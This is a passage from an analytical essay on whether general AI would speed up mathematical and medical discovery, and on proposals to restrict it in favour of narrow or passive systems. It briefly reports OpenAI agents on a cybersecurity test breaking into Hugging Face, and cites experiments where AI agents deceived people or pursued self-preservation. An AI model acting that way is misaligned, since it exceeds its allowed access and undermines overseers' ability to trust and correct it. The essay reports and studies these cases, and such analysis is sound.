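The results of 2026 weaken this considerably. If 10^26 operations were enough to train most of that year's Claude models, a run of 2 × 10^29 would be 2,000 times as large. By Ho and colleagues' formula, that would add about 1.3 to a model's capability without any better algorithms, more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. With the lowest value of *k*, the gain would be about 0.9, which is still substantial. AI began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news.

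Scaling laws predict average performance on text or benchmarks, not how much capability an unsolved problem requires. A single theorem may need an idea that no model of feasible size would produce.

Inference compute can make up for only part of a shortfall in a model's ability. At $100 to $1,000 an attempt, the rough cost of one of OpenAI's October results, $1 billion buys 1 million to 10 million attempts. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a proof, a determined company could afford to get it. If the chance is one in a trillion, the search would cost at least $100 trillion, about as much as the world economy produces in a year. Better training can raise the chance, since small gains in reliability at each step multiply over a long proof.

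The argument is stronger for problems that remain open in the 2030s. If spending stops growing around 2029 and better algorithms depend on more computing power, both sources of improvement will slow. A problem slightly too hard for the models of 2030 could then remain unsolved for decades, as *Slowdown After 2028* suggests, unless researchers find a much more efficient way to train AI or somebody builds a specialised system that makes the problem easier.

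## Which problems depend on experiments and data more than on intelligence?

The Lean and Mathlib communities used computers to confirm the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after its release. Nobody can check a cancer drug that way, because doctors have to give it to patients and wait. If most of the delay in medicine comes from such waiting or from missing measurements, more capable AI of any kind will speed up cures only slightly. Emilia Javorsky, a physician, thinks this is largely true. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks AI could produce up to a century of medical progress in ten years.

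### Javorsky's argument

*How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026) disputes the assumption that cures are missing because people aren't intelligent enough to find them. Javorsky, who wrote the essay, works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The essay says that medical knowledge, by some estimates, took 50 years to double in the 1950s and only 73 days by 2020, yet drug approvals in the United States stayed flat. The five-year survival rate for oesophageal cancer, which killed Javorsky's father, rose only from 20% to 21.9% in 14 years.

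The general figures are weak evidence. Anything that doubles every 73 days grows 32-fold in a year, and useful knowledge can hardly be growing that fast. US approvals of new drugs have roughly doubled since the 2000s, to about 50 a year. The American Cancer Society reports that the age-adjusted US cancer death rate fell by 34% between 1991 and 2022, although Javorsky describes cancer mortality as largely flat.

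Javorsky's points about the disease are stronger. "The Hallmarks of Cancer", a standard list of the features that cancers share, grew from six entries in 2000 to at least 14 in 2022. Even within one tumour, cells can have different faults, so a drug may kill some and spare the rest. Biology also has no short set of rules like those of chess. According to Javorsky, enough AI chips to cover the Earth would take the age of the universe to simulate one person for a week. Useful predictions are still possible without such a simulation, as AlphaFold shows.

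Without rules to reason from, AI has to learn from measurements, many of which don't exist. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Javorsky noted that the United States has no national collection of cancer patients' genetic data and scans, let alone one comparable to the protein database used to train AlphaFold. American hospitals built their electronic records around billing. Up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate, by Javorsky's figures, and failed experiments often go unpublished.

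Cancer researchers describe the same shortage. Zhou (2026), in *AI can unlock cancer's complexities*, says fragmented datasets are holding back AI in immunotherapy, which uses the immune system to attack tumours. Trey Ideker, who leads a government-funded cancer programme, told Fortune (2025) that AI and big data could make "a massive dent" in cancer within eight years, but that AI alone would not solve it.

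Some data also take years to appear. A person who catches COVID-19 usually has symptoms within 7 to 10 days, so a vaccine trial can produce results quickly, but Javorsky says cancer trials usually need to follow patients for five or six years. Tests in mice are faster, but 97% of the treatments that cure mice fail in people.

Even a drug that works may not reach patients. Doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve to slow resistance, so the drugs earn little, and Javorsky says this is why halicin is still unavailable. In *F Cancer*, Marcus repeats another of Javorsky's examples, tanespimycin, which was difficult to make and had little time left on its patent. US regulators also consider a drug's average effect when deciding whether to approve it, so one that works remarkably well in 30% of patients may fail.

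Javorsky wants more money for AI that already exists. Systems trained on mammograms detect breast cancer early, and others predict whether a new compound will be toxic, design molecules, or help surgeons see whether they have removed the whole tumour. AI could also cut the cost of making CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells and costs more than $400,000. Most of these tools are narrow systems from start-ups and universities.

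The essay predicts that private investors will spend $540 billion on building superintelligence in 2026, and contrasts this with the National Cancer Institute's budget of $7.2 billion. But people who invest in data centres would not necessarily have funded cancer research instead. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who agrees with much of the essay, thinks it underrates the benefit of better algorithms, since today's AI still reasons poorly about biology.

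### Amodei's argument

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei accepts many of the same limits and asks how much extra intelligence helps when everything else stays the same. A laboratory short of data may gain little from more intelligence, just as an air force short of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei lists five factors that can hold progress back.

| Factor | Example | How AI might get around it |
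|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Develop laboratory tests that replace animal experiments |
| Need for data | Physicists cannot choose between theories without new measurements | Help to build a bigger particle accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems, such as three bodies in orbit around each other | Very little: even powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead |
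| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements for clinical trials | Help to improve the trial system |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years depends on what he calls powerful AI. This AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for weeks and direct laboratory equipment, and available in millions of copies.

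Amodei claims that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. He thinks more talent could increase the rate of these discoveries at least tenfold, because the same few people often make several of them, and many could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Many such discoveries don't depend on each other, so AI could pursue them in parallel.

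This is a good reply to Javorsky's point that the world already has more scientists than it can equip, because there can be too many researchers and still too few exceptional ideas. But the CRISPR example is less clear, because some of the 25 years went into laboratory work rather than waiting for somebody to have the idea. Researchers confirmed only in 2007 that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses, and they needed experiments to do so.

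Amodei says cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year and that AI might cut both deaths and new cases by 95% or more. At 2% a year, a 95% fall in the death rate would take 148 years, so his estimate depends on AI compressing more than a century of ordinary progress.

Amodei has kept to the forecast. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reports that Claude found a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes. If it proves useful, it will be an example of the kind of discovery the forecast relies on. In November 2026, a video for investors in Anthropic's planned share sale applied the forecast to four diseases. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) pointed out that the forecast period in the original essay begins only once powerful AI exists. Models that fail more than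 half of ordinary freelance projects don't clearly qualify as powerful AI.

*Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, and other doctors called the timeline impossible. In Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, drug company executives similarly objected that AI cannot bypass trials and approvals. Others think Amodei is too cautious, because a far more intelligent AI might find ways around these limits that nobody can foresee. That is possible, but we can't use it to estimate how long a cure would take.

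### Why trials take so long

Amodei thinks clinical trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and only a large study can distinguish such a small benefit from chance. Regulators approved COVID-19 vaccines in about nine months, and Amodei expects that a highly effective drug could go through the whole process in about a year. Javorsky replies that scientists had already spent a decade developing and testing the vaccine technology. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* adds that a better drug does not speed up recruiting 1,000 patients at ten sites, satisfying regulators or shipping refrigerated vials.

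Amodei is right that better drugs need smaller trials. For a trial with two equal groups, the number of patients needed in each is roughly

*n* = 7.8 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the survival rates without and with the drug. The factor 7.8 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If a drug raises five-year survival from 20% to 25%, each group needs about 1,100 patients. If it raises survival to 60%, about 20 are enough, and a hospital could recruit them much sooner.

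But five-year survival takes five years to measure, even in 40 people. A dramatic benefit might be obvious in the first year, although rare or late side effects would not be. Doctors could use a surrogate marker, such as a blood test that shows early whether a treatment is working. AI vs Cancer's *The Roadmap Forward* calls finding such a marker the most valuable technical problem in medicine. Researchers would still have to follow the disease through at least one full course to confirm that the marker predicts the outcome.

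Suppose a drug takes 4 years to discover and 8 years to test. (OpenAI puts the average length of clinical trials at nearly 7.5 years.) If AI made discovery instantaneous, the drug would still take 8 years instead of 12. Amodei expects AI to speed up biology as a whole tenfold. To speed up this drug's development that much, AI would also have to shorten testing to about 14 months.

The calculation changes if early candidates fail. Suppose the company develops three candidates one after another, and the first two fail at the end of testing before the third succeeds.

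| Change | Years until a drug works |
|---|---|
| None | 36 |
| Discovery takes no time | 24 |
| The first candidate works, but discovery still takes 4 years | 12 |
| The first candidate works and discovery takes no time | 8 |

Choosing the right candidate saves twice as much time as discovering candidates instantly. In practice, many failures come early and companies test several drugs at once, so the savings would be smaller. Still, the example shows why AI's ability to predict which drugs will work in people matters more than how quickly it proposes molecules.

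### Could better experiments replace more experiments?

Amodei argues that powerful AI would do everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and inventing new ways to measure things, and that sceptics wrongly imagine it as just a tool for analysing data. Such an AI might need far fewer experiments.

Suppose one gene out of 1,000 makes a tumour resist a drug, and a laboratory can switch off any group of genes in a dish of tumour cells and see whether the resistance disappears. Testing one gene at a time could take 999 experiments. Switching off half of the remaining suspects each time takes at most ten. The laboratory can also run all ten experiments at once, instead of waiting for each result, by giving each gene a different ten-digit binary number. The first experiment switches off every gene whose first digit is 1, the second every gene whose second digit is 1, and so on.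 If the resistance disappears in an experiment, the corresponding digit of the responsible gene's number is 1, and otherwise it is 0, so the ten results together identify the gene.

Good design has cut the number of experiments about a hundredfold and reduced the waiting to a single round. No designer, however intelligent, could guarantee an answer with nine such experiments, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish at most 512 genes. Prior knowledge could shorten the list of candidate genes, but that knowledge had to come from earlier measurements. Real experiments would also be harder, because switching off 500 genes would probably kill the cells and resistance often involves several genes.

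Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) argue in *Discovery Foundation Models* that the choice of experiment matters because repeating a measurement, even a million times, cannot decide between two explanations that predict the same result. A researcher has to find a measurement on which they disagree. Their drug-discovery system, GALILEO, proposes biological targets and designs peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Robots and people then test them. Over five rounds, the results changed which targets the system pursued and which tests it chose. This shows that AI can take part in the whole cycle, but each round still needed a laboratory.

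Transformer grants that superhuman AI could help researchers choose which experiments are worth running, but rejects the idea that it could simulate human disease from first principles. Better intelligence can therefore make many experiments unnecessary, but not all of them. It will eliminate the most where experiments are quick and laboratories can run many at once, as with cells in a dish, and the fewest where each experiment takes years and involves patients.

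### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted the results available by the end of 2023. Of 24 AI-discovered drugs and vaccines that had completed Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 (88%) succeeded, compared with a historical average of 40% to 65%. In Phase 2, which looks for signs that a drug works, 4 out of 10 succeeded, about the usual rate. With so few trials, the true Phase 2 rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

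They estimated that 9% to 18% of AI-discovered drugs would succeed overall, compared with 5% to 10% of others, assuming historical success rates in Phase 3, the large trials that usually precede approval. A company would then have to test 6 to 11 drugs for each success, instead of 10 to 20. This would be a large reduction, but almost all of it comes from Phase 1.

Rentosertib is the best-known drug for which AI chose both the biological target and the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed and tested it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. One AI system picked out a protein called TNIK as a likely cause of scarring, and another designed molecules to block it. The company went from choosing the target to choosing the drug in about 18 months.

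The Phase 2a trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. The trial mainly tested safety. Twelve of the 17 patients on placebo and 15 of the 18 on the highest dose had at least one side effect, and some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

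Doctors also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can forcibly breathe out. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 ml on placebo. The 95% confidence intervals, which show the uncertainty in these averages, were 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for placebo. A rough calculation from these intervals puts the drug's benefit between about zero and nearly 250 ml. The result is promising, but it needs a larger and longer trial. It came more than four years after Insilico chose the molecule, well over twice as long as the company took to find it.

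Other trial results are mixed. Recursion, another AI drug company, used image analysis to find a possible treatment for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain. Scans from a 62-patient trial looked encouraging at first, but longer follow-up did not confirm the benefit, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, had succeeded in Phase 3. In more than half of patients, psoriasis cleared by at least 90% in 16 weeks. Nimbus and Schrödinger had designed the molecule with physics simulations and machine learning, so whether it counts as an AI-designed drug depends on the definition.

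Zasocitinib blocks a protein that an approved psoriasis drug already blocked, so its designers knew the biological approach worked and could concentrate on chemistry. Together with the difference between Phase 1 and Phase 2, this suggests that AI has so far helped more with making good molecules than with working out what causes a disease. Confirming this would take far more trials.

### Tests of open-ended research

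Amodei's forecast assumes AI that can both answer questions about research and carry it out. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability on 26 partly solved problems from six sciences. An agent receives puzzling observations, runs its own experiments in a simulator or on an existing model, and submits an explanation and a program that makes predictions. In one problem about an Antarctic ice shelf, the agent has to explain why ice deforms differently when squeezed than when stretched.

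The benchmark scores the accuracy of the predictions separately from the insights the explanation supports. It also checks whether the explanation is consistent with basic facts of the field.

| | Predictive accuracy | Insights | Problems where the explanation broke a basic constraint, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 |

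The agents predicted almost as well as people but explained much less. Geng and colleagues found that the agents concentrated on fitting the data and seldom ran experiments to resolve uncertainties. A lack of laboratory access can't explain this, because every experiment ran on a computer.

The comparison favours people in some ways. The human answers came from published research, which had no time limit, while each agent had four hours and one chip. Some questions were based on what scientists had already found, so an agent with a different but valuable insight might get no credit for it. These conditions probably exaggerate the gap in insight, but not the number of explanations that contradicted basic facts.

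Du and Chung's *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports large gains from a different set-up, a system called Station. Six agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and read each other's papers. A seventh makes them keep to a direction for a minimum time, and each agent must periodically assess whether a human researcher would find its work important. Du and Chung gave Station the questions from three recent papers on AI but withheld the answers. It rediscovered 62.7% of the findings on average, compared with 15.4% for OpenAI's Codex agents and at most 20.6% for another research system.

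Station's score on one paper fell from 75.8% to 57.9% without the supervisor and the self-assessment. Agents tend to move on to easier questions and then treat these as important, which Du and Chung call the streetlight effect. The full system still often missed findings that required sustained work on an earlier result. Some of the papers may have been in the models' training data, but the Codex agents ran on one of the same models and did far worse, so memorization is unlikely to explain most of Station's success.

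All three papers were about AI research, where an experiment may take minutes. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* argues that the natural sciences are harder because their feedback is slow and incomplete. Its main example is the search for a solid electrolyte, the material that carries charged atoms through a new type of battery. A quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only indirect evidence of whether a material is stable. Making the material can take months, and someone then has to interpret the result.

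The paper also points to knowledge that is never published. Chemists know which published recipes need unwritten adjustments, and several laboratories may have abandoned a material without reporting it, so a model trained on the literature learns only from the successes. Another obstacle is the choice of problem. An AI system can search for a material that conducts well, but people have to decide whether conductivity matters more than ease of manufacture. A study of 41.3 million papers found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, while the range of topics shrank by nearly 5%.

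Narrow systems would face some of these obstacles too, since they also need experiments and cannot choose their own problems. But developers can build a field's basic constraints into a narrow system, and it cannot switch to an easier question. It can also learn from failed experiments if someone supplies the records. In 2016 Paul Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished failed experiments, and it predicted the conditions for making new crystals better than experienced chemists did. A general model could learn from the same records, so the advantage came from the data rather than from the model being narrow.

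### Controlling a fusion reactor

Fusion is a useful comparison with cancer because physicists know the basic equations. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. In 2022, Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and a Swiss laboratory trained a neural network in a simulator to control a tokamak. The network then adjusted the real machine's 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second, holding the plasma in several shapes. In 2024, a team led by Jaemin Seo trained another system to predict one kind of instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and adjust the plasma to avoid it.

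A narrow system was enough in both cases, because researchers had a clear objective and either a good simulator or thousands of records from earlier runs. A general language model would probably be too slow to control the coils, though it could help write the program.

Fusion power requires experimental data as well as control of the plasma. Different models of turbulence predict different power outputs for the same reactor, which is the starting point of one EurekaBench problem. Neural networks can sometimes predict the overall behaviour of a turbulent system without calculating every detail (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), but a network trained on the wrong turbulence model would repeat that model's errors. The surest test is to build a reactor and measure its output. Under its 2024 schedule, ITER, the international fusion project in France, will start research in 2034 and start using the fuel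 planned for power plants in 2039.

Engineers also need to know how reactor walls and magnets hold up after years of neutron bombardment. General AI might find a cheaper design or a faster way to build it, and it could plan experiments that answer several questions at once. But it would still have to wait for some of the results, just as a cancer researcher has to wait for five-year survival figures. Reactors of the same design behave much more alike than patients do, though, so engineers can apply what they learn from one to the next.

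### Which obstacles could AI remove?

| Obstacle | Narrow AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a promising molecule or control method | Can remove it where there are good examples or a simulator | Can often remove it, partly by using narrow systems |
| Scattered, inconsistent data | Helps once people have organised the data | Could do much of the organising, if the owners grant access |
| Choosing questions and experiments | Can rank experiments for a fixed goal | Does this unreliably now; AI as good as the best scientists would remove it |
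| Measurements that nobody has made | Can reduce how many are needed | Could reduce the number further and direct robots to make them |
| Waiting for a disease to develop or a material to age | Can look for early signs of the outcome | Could also invent faster tests, but someone must first compare them with the real outcome |
| Unprofitable drugs and unsuitable rules | Can lower costs | Can lower costs and propose reforms, which people have to adopt |

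General AI has the biggest advantage in work that connects one specialised task to the next. Fortune (2026) reports that the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which both do biological research, are using agents built on Claude for analysis, annotation and coordination, tasks that can make a project take years. A team of people with narrow tools can do the same work, so general AI isn't necessary, but it could save a lot of time.

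Neither general nor self-improving AI can provide the result of an experiment that nobody has run, or make a company sell a drug at a loss. Javorsky is therefore right that superintelligence would not be enough to cure cancer, but it could still add a lot by making the remaining experiments fewer and better chosen. Whether Amodei's timetable is realistic depends on how much of medicine's usual delay comes from missed ideas and poor choices of drug rather than from waiting for patients' results. The trial record so far shows faster discovery and perhaps safer molecules, but no clear improvement in choosing treatments that work.

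## Could society rely on narrow AI and forgo general AI?

Companies that build general AI often justify it by the cures and discoveries it could bring. If narrow systems could deliver the same things, that justification would fail, and governments could restrict general AI without giving up those benefits. If general AI would only deliver them sooner, governments would have to weigh the value of getting them earlier against the greater risk.

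The best-known call for restriction is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025. It demands a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably. More than 71,000 people have signed it. The institute says they include eight Nobel laureates, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

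The statement's preamble contrasts superintelligence with AI tools, which it says may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. But the ban would cover only AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Less capable general models would stay legal, probably including the ones behind the proofs of 2026. Most of the more detailed proposals also allow some general AI, but they differ in whether they would limit its breadth, autonomy or ability.

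### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, sets out one of the most detailed alternatives in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that society could get the same abilities from a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task, as from a single agent that learns everything, pursues long-term goals and rewrites itself, which is how many writers had imagined advanced AI.

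An AI system can have broad knowledge without having broad goals, and translation is the main example. A translation system turns one text into another and then stops. It might translate better if it knew a lot about psychology, history and chemistry, but its developers would still train it only to translate well and cheaply.

Some of the services would develop new services. AI research consists of tasks such as designing, training and testing systems, and developers can automate these one at a time. AI could then speed up its own development without any single system rewriting itself. So Drexler sees no compelling practical reason to build self-modifying agents.

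In drug research, for example, several services might propose biological targets and others might criticise the proposals. People would choose a target, and another service would design a molecule for it. Each service would have limited time and computation, and people could test or replace it separately. In a later summary, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler compares this to how organisations sent spacecraft to the Moon without any one person understanding the whole project. Drexler also expects that systems with different training and opposing tasks, such as planners and critics, would be unlikely to collude.

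Drexler's model, which he calls "comprehensive AI services", includes more than narrow AI. He intends "comprehensive" to mean much the same as "general". Together, the services could do anything AGI could do, and some of them would know about many subjects. Drexler also admits that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Advanced services would make AGI easier to build, and he thinks somebody probably would build it unless others actively prevented it.

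The proofs of 2026 fit the services model fairly well. People gave the models particular problems, Lean checked many of the answers, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported a model rewriting itself. But AI systems given a limited task can still act outside it. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. Drexler had warned that dangerous behaviour could emerge from interactions among services and that this needed further study.

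### An AI that answers questions but does not act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose building AI that is general but not autonomous. They cite experiments in which AI agents deceived people or pursued goals nobody had given them, such as self-preservation. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer.

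Researchers might ask a Scientist AI how likely a new drug is to damage the liver, and then decide for themselves whether to test it. A Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm. Another program would block the action if the chance was too high.

A Scientist AI would have to be very general to answer questions about every science. It could also become part of an agent. For example, it could estimate which step of a proof was most likely to work, and a simple program could try that step in Lean, feed back the result and query it again. Together they would work much like AlphaProof. This would be fairly safe if the program could only write proofs, but someone could build a similar loop for hacking.

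### Aguirre's rule

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes a legal framework in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). It rates AI on three properties:

- *Autonomy* is the ability to carry out complex tasks of many steps without much human oversight.
- *Generality* is a wide range of uses, including tasks for which nobody deliberately trained the system.
- *Intelligence* is expert-level performance. A narrow system needs it only at its best tasks, but a general one needs it across a broad range.

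By Aguirre's standard, AlphaFold is intelligent but not general, and GPT-4 is general but neither autonomous nor intelligent. He argues that nobody should build a system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent until they can guarantee that it is safe and controllable. Under his proposal, the requirements become stricter with each of these properties that a system has.

| System | Before training | Before release |
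|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a documented argument that the system is safe, depending on the risk |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | A documented safety argument and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety plan | A guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and an off-switch that nobody can remove |
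| Above the computing cap | Banned until an international agreement lifts the cap | Banned until an international agreement lifts the cap |

Regulation takes years, so Aguirre would change liability law first. Developers of systems that are strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm the systems caused, even if the developers had been careful. Executives could face criminal penalties for the worst negligence. Developers could return to ordinary liability by showing that their system was small, weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. This would give companies a financial reason to build tools instead of AGI.

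The cap is 10^27 operations for training, or 10^20 operations a second for running a model, which is roughly the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. When Aguirre proposed it in March 2025, no company had used that much computation to train a model. The results of 2026 suggest that the cap is too high to serve its purpose. Most of the Claude models released that year used less than a tenth of the computation it allows. Some might even have been exempt from the stricter liability as "small" systems, because the threshold for that exemption could be as high as a tenth of the cap. Others might have exceeded the threshold, because Aguirre includes computation that companies usually don't count, such as any used to train a larger model from which the system learned.

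Better training methods would weaken the cap further because they keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability. Aguirre expected that regulators might have to lower the cap and that computation could eventually stop being a useful measure.

Companies may also be selling systems already that are strong in all three properties. Claude Fable 5.2, working by itself, can match a professional's work on 41% of a varied set of freelance projects. If that counts as expert-level performance across a broad range of tasks, enforcing the rule would mean withdrawing a product that people already use, which is politically harder than stopping one that doesn't exist yet.

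### Superintelligence in one domain at a time

In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced that the company would build "humanist superintelligence". He describes this in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) as AI that focuses on particular problems and has limited autonomy. Separate superintelligent systems for different domains should be easier to control than one system that does everything.

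The main example is MAI-DxO, a system for diagnosing patients. Suleyman reports that it solved 85% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors solved about 20% at best. The real gap is probably smaller, because the doctors in Microsoft's study had to work without colleagues, reference books or AI. More importantly, MAI-DxO is only partly narrow, because it coordinates general language models. It got its best results with OpenAI's o3.

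Another of Suleyman's examples, an AI companion that would help anyone to learn, work and feel supported, spans more than one domain. Microsoft AI has since put more emphasis on scale. In June 2026 it launched seven of its own models, and Suleyman (2026), in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, predicted that the computation used to train leading models would increase a thousandfold within three years. Jungco (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO*, reports that Suleyman called the new models' abilities building blocks for superintelligence. *Microsoft Build 2026* (Microsoft AI, 2026) still describes humanist superintelligence as the company's goal. Selling a separate product for each domain may make AI easier to control, but society would still rely on general AI if those products ran on the same general models.

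### Is specialisation simply better engineering?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, defend specialisation for its performance rather than its safety in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that even people are not truly general. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is the best human chess player but is bad at chess compared with a computer. Given limited resources, a system that concentrates on one task should beat one that spreads its capacity over many, and training on unrelated tasks can make a model worse at each. They expect an AI that folds both proteins and laundry to be worse at folding proteins than a specialist.

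Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They think the brain is general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything a computer can. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, so they can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks.

The protein example is plausible, since specialised systems still predict protein structures best. But Goldfeder and colleagues concede that a large model could match a specialist by sending each question to a specialised part of its network. Once that exception is allowed, it is hard to think of a result that would count against their view. They also want AI that can learn to beat humans at any task humans can do. Someone worried about losing control of AI would find such a system about as alarming as AGI.

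LeCun has argued that language models are unreliable over long tasks because errors accumulate. With an error rate of one in a million lines, a proof of 17 million lines would be correct about once in 24 million attempts. Alpöge and Claude nevertheless produced a proof that long, because Lean could reject mistakes and they could correct them. The results of 2026 therefore weaken LeCun's argument where a computer can check the work, but not where there is no verifier.

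### Would tools turn into agents?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that society could not rely on passive tools for long. A tool works out the best action and shows it to a person, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent also carries it out. Gwern gives two reasons for expecting agents to outcompete tools.

One reason is speed. If a person's checks take up half the time in a process, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the process. As the AI improves, the person may also do more harm than good. In the late 1990s, a human and a computer playing chess together did better than either alone. By about 2007, according to Gwern, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided the games.

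The other reason is that agency makes an AI system more intelligent. An agent can choose which examples to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next. AlphaGo, for example, became superhuman only through self-play. An agent can also do anything a tool can, by offering advice and taking no other action. So with enough training data, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

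Developers may get agents without trying to. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI to solve harder problems tends to make it behave more like an agent. It adds that companies want agents anyway, because their customers do.

The results of 2026 support Gwern's claim about performance. OpenAI used agents for Navier–Stokes and most of its October release. But an agent need not be general. AlphaGo, for example, chose its own moves but could only play Go. Gwern's argument is therefore a stronger objection to Scientist AI than to narrow systems.

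Gwern also quotes Nick Bostrom's objection to narrow systems, which is that a modern economy has too many different tasks for developers to write a special program for each, and some tasks would change before the programs were ready. This is a good reason to expect demand for general AI, but a society that mainly wants cures for a few dozen diseases would need far fewer programs.

Keeping people involved slows research proportionally more when the other steps are fast. Suppose a researcher takes a day to approve each experiment. If the experiment takes a month, automatic approval would save only about 3% of the time. If a computer can run the experiment in a minute, automatic approval would save almost all of the time. Medicine could therefore rely on tools with little loss of speed. Mathematics would lose much more speed, but agents are also safer there because a wrong proof seldom hurts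 anyone. The choice is harder in AI research, because many experiments are quick and mistakes could be dangerous.

Drexler replies that people can use agents for limited tasks without building one agent that pursues goals of its own. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a mostly sympathetic essay, argues that he says too little about when people might still want such an agent. Competition is one possible reason. Suleyman concedes that less safe forms of superintelligence might develop faster, and thinks companies and governments will have to coordinate to prevent this. Gwern expects regulation to slow the spread of agents but not to remove the pressure to use them.

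### What delay would cost

It is now fairly clear what mathematics would lose if society had to forgo general AI. If governments had banned general models in 2025, mathematicians would probably still have no proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That would be a loss, but few people's lives depend on the answer.

Amodei and Hassabis think general AI is the quickest route to curing diseases. Aguirre accepts that curing all diseases would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost", but he argues that medical advances would be of little use if AI led to a global war or the collapse of society. He also argues that society can build AGI later, once it is safe, and that almost everyone will still benefit.

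The last point is too optimistic about how many people would die in the meantime. About 10 million people a year die of cancer. If more capable AI would prevent half of those deaths, a five-year delay would result in 25 million more deaths, or about 0.3% of the world's population. If it would prevent half of all deaths, about 30 million a year, the same delay would result in 150 million more deaths, or nearly 2%.

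These percentages can be compared directly with the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Among people alive today, a five-year delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced that risk by more than 0.3 percentage points in the first case, or nearly 2 in the second. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay. So would counting years of life instead of lives, because most people who die of disease are old.

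On the other hand, a delay that did not reduce the risk would cause deaths for no benefit. That could happen if one country stopped and another carried on, or if companies kept improving their methods during the ban and then moved even faster once it ended.

Five years is only an illustration. If Javorsky is right that medical progress is limited mostly by trials and missing data, forgoing more capable AI would delay cures much less than if Amodei is right. The proposals would also leave researchers with a great deal of AI, since Aguirre would allow superhuman narrow systems and, subject to safety rules, general ones at about human level. The relevant delay is therefore how much later cures would arrive with these systems than with AGI.

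### Can a law define a narrow system?

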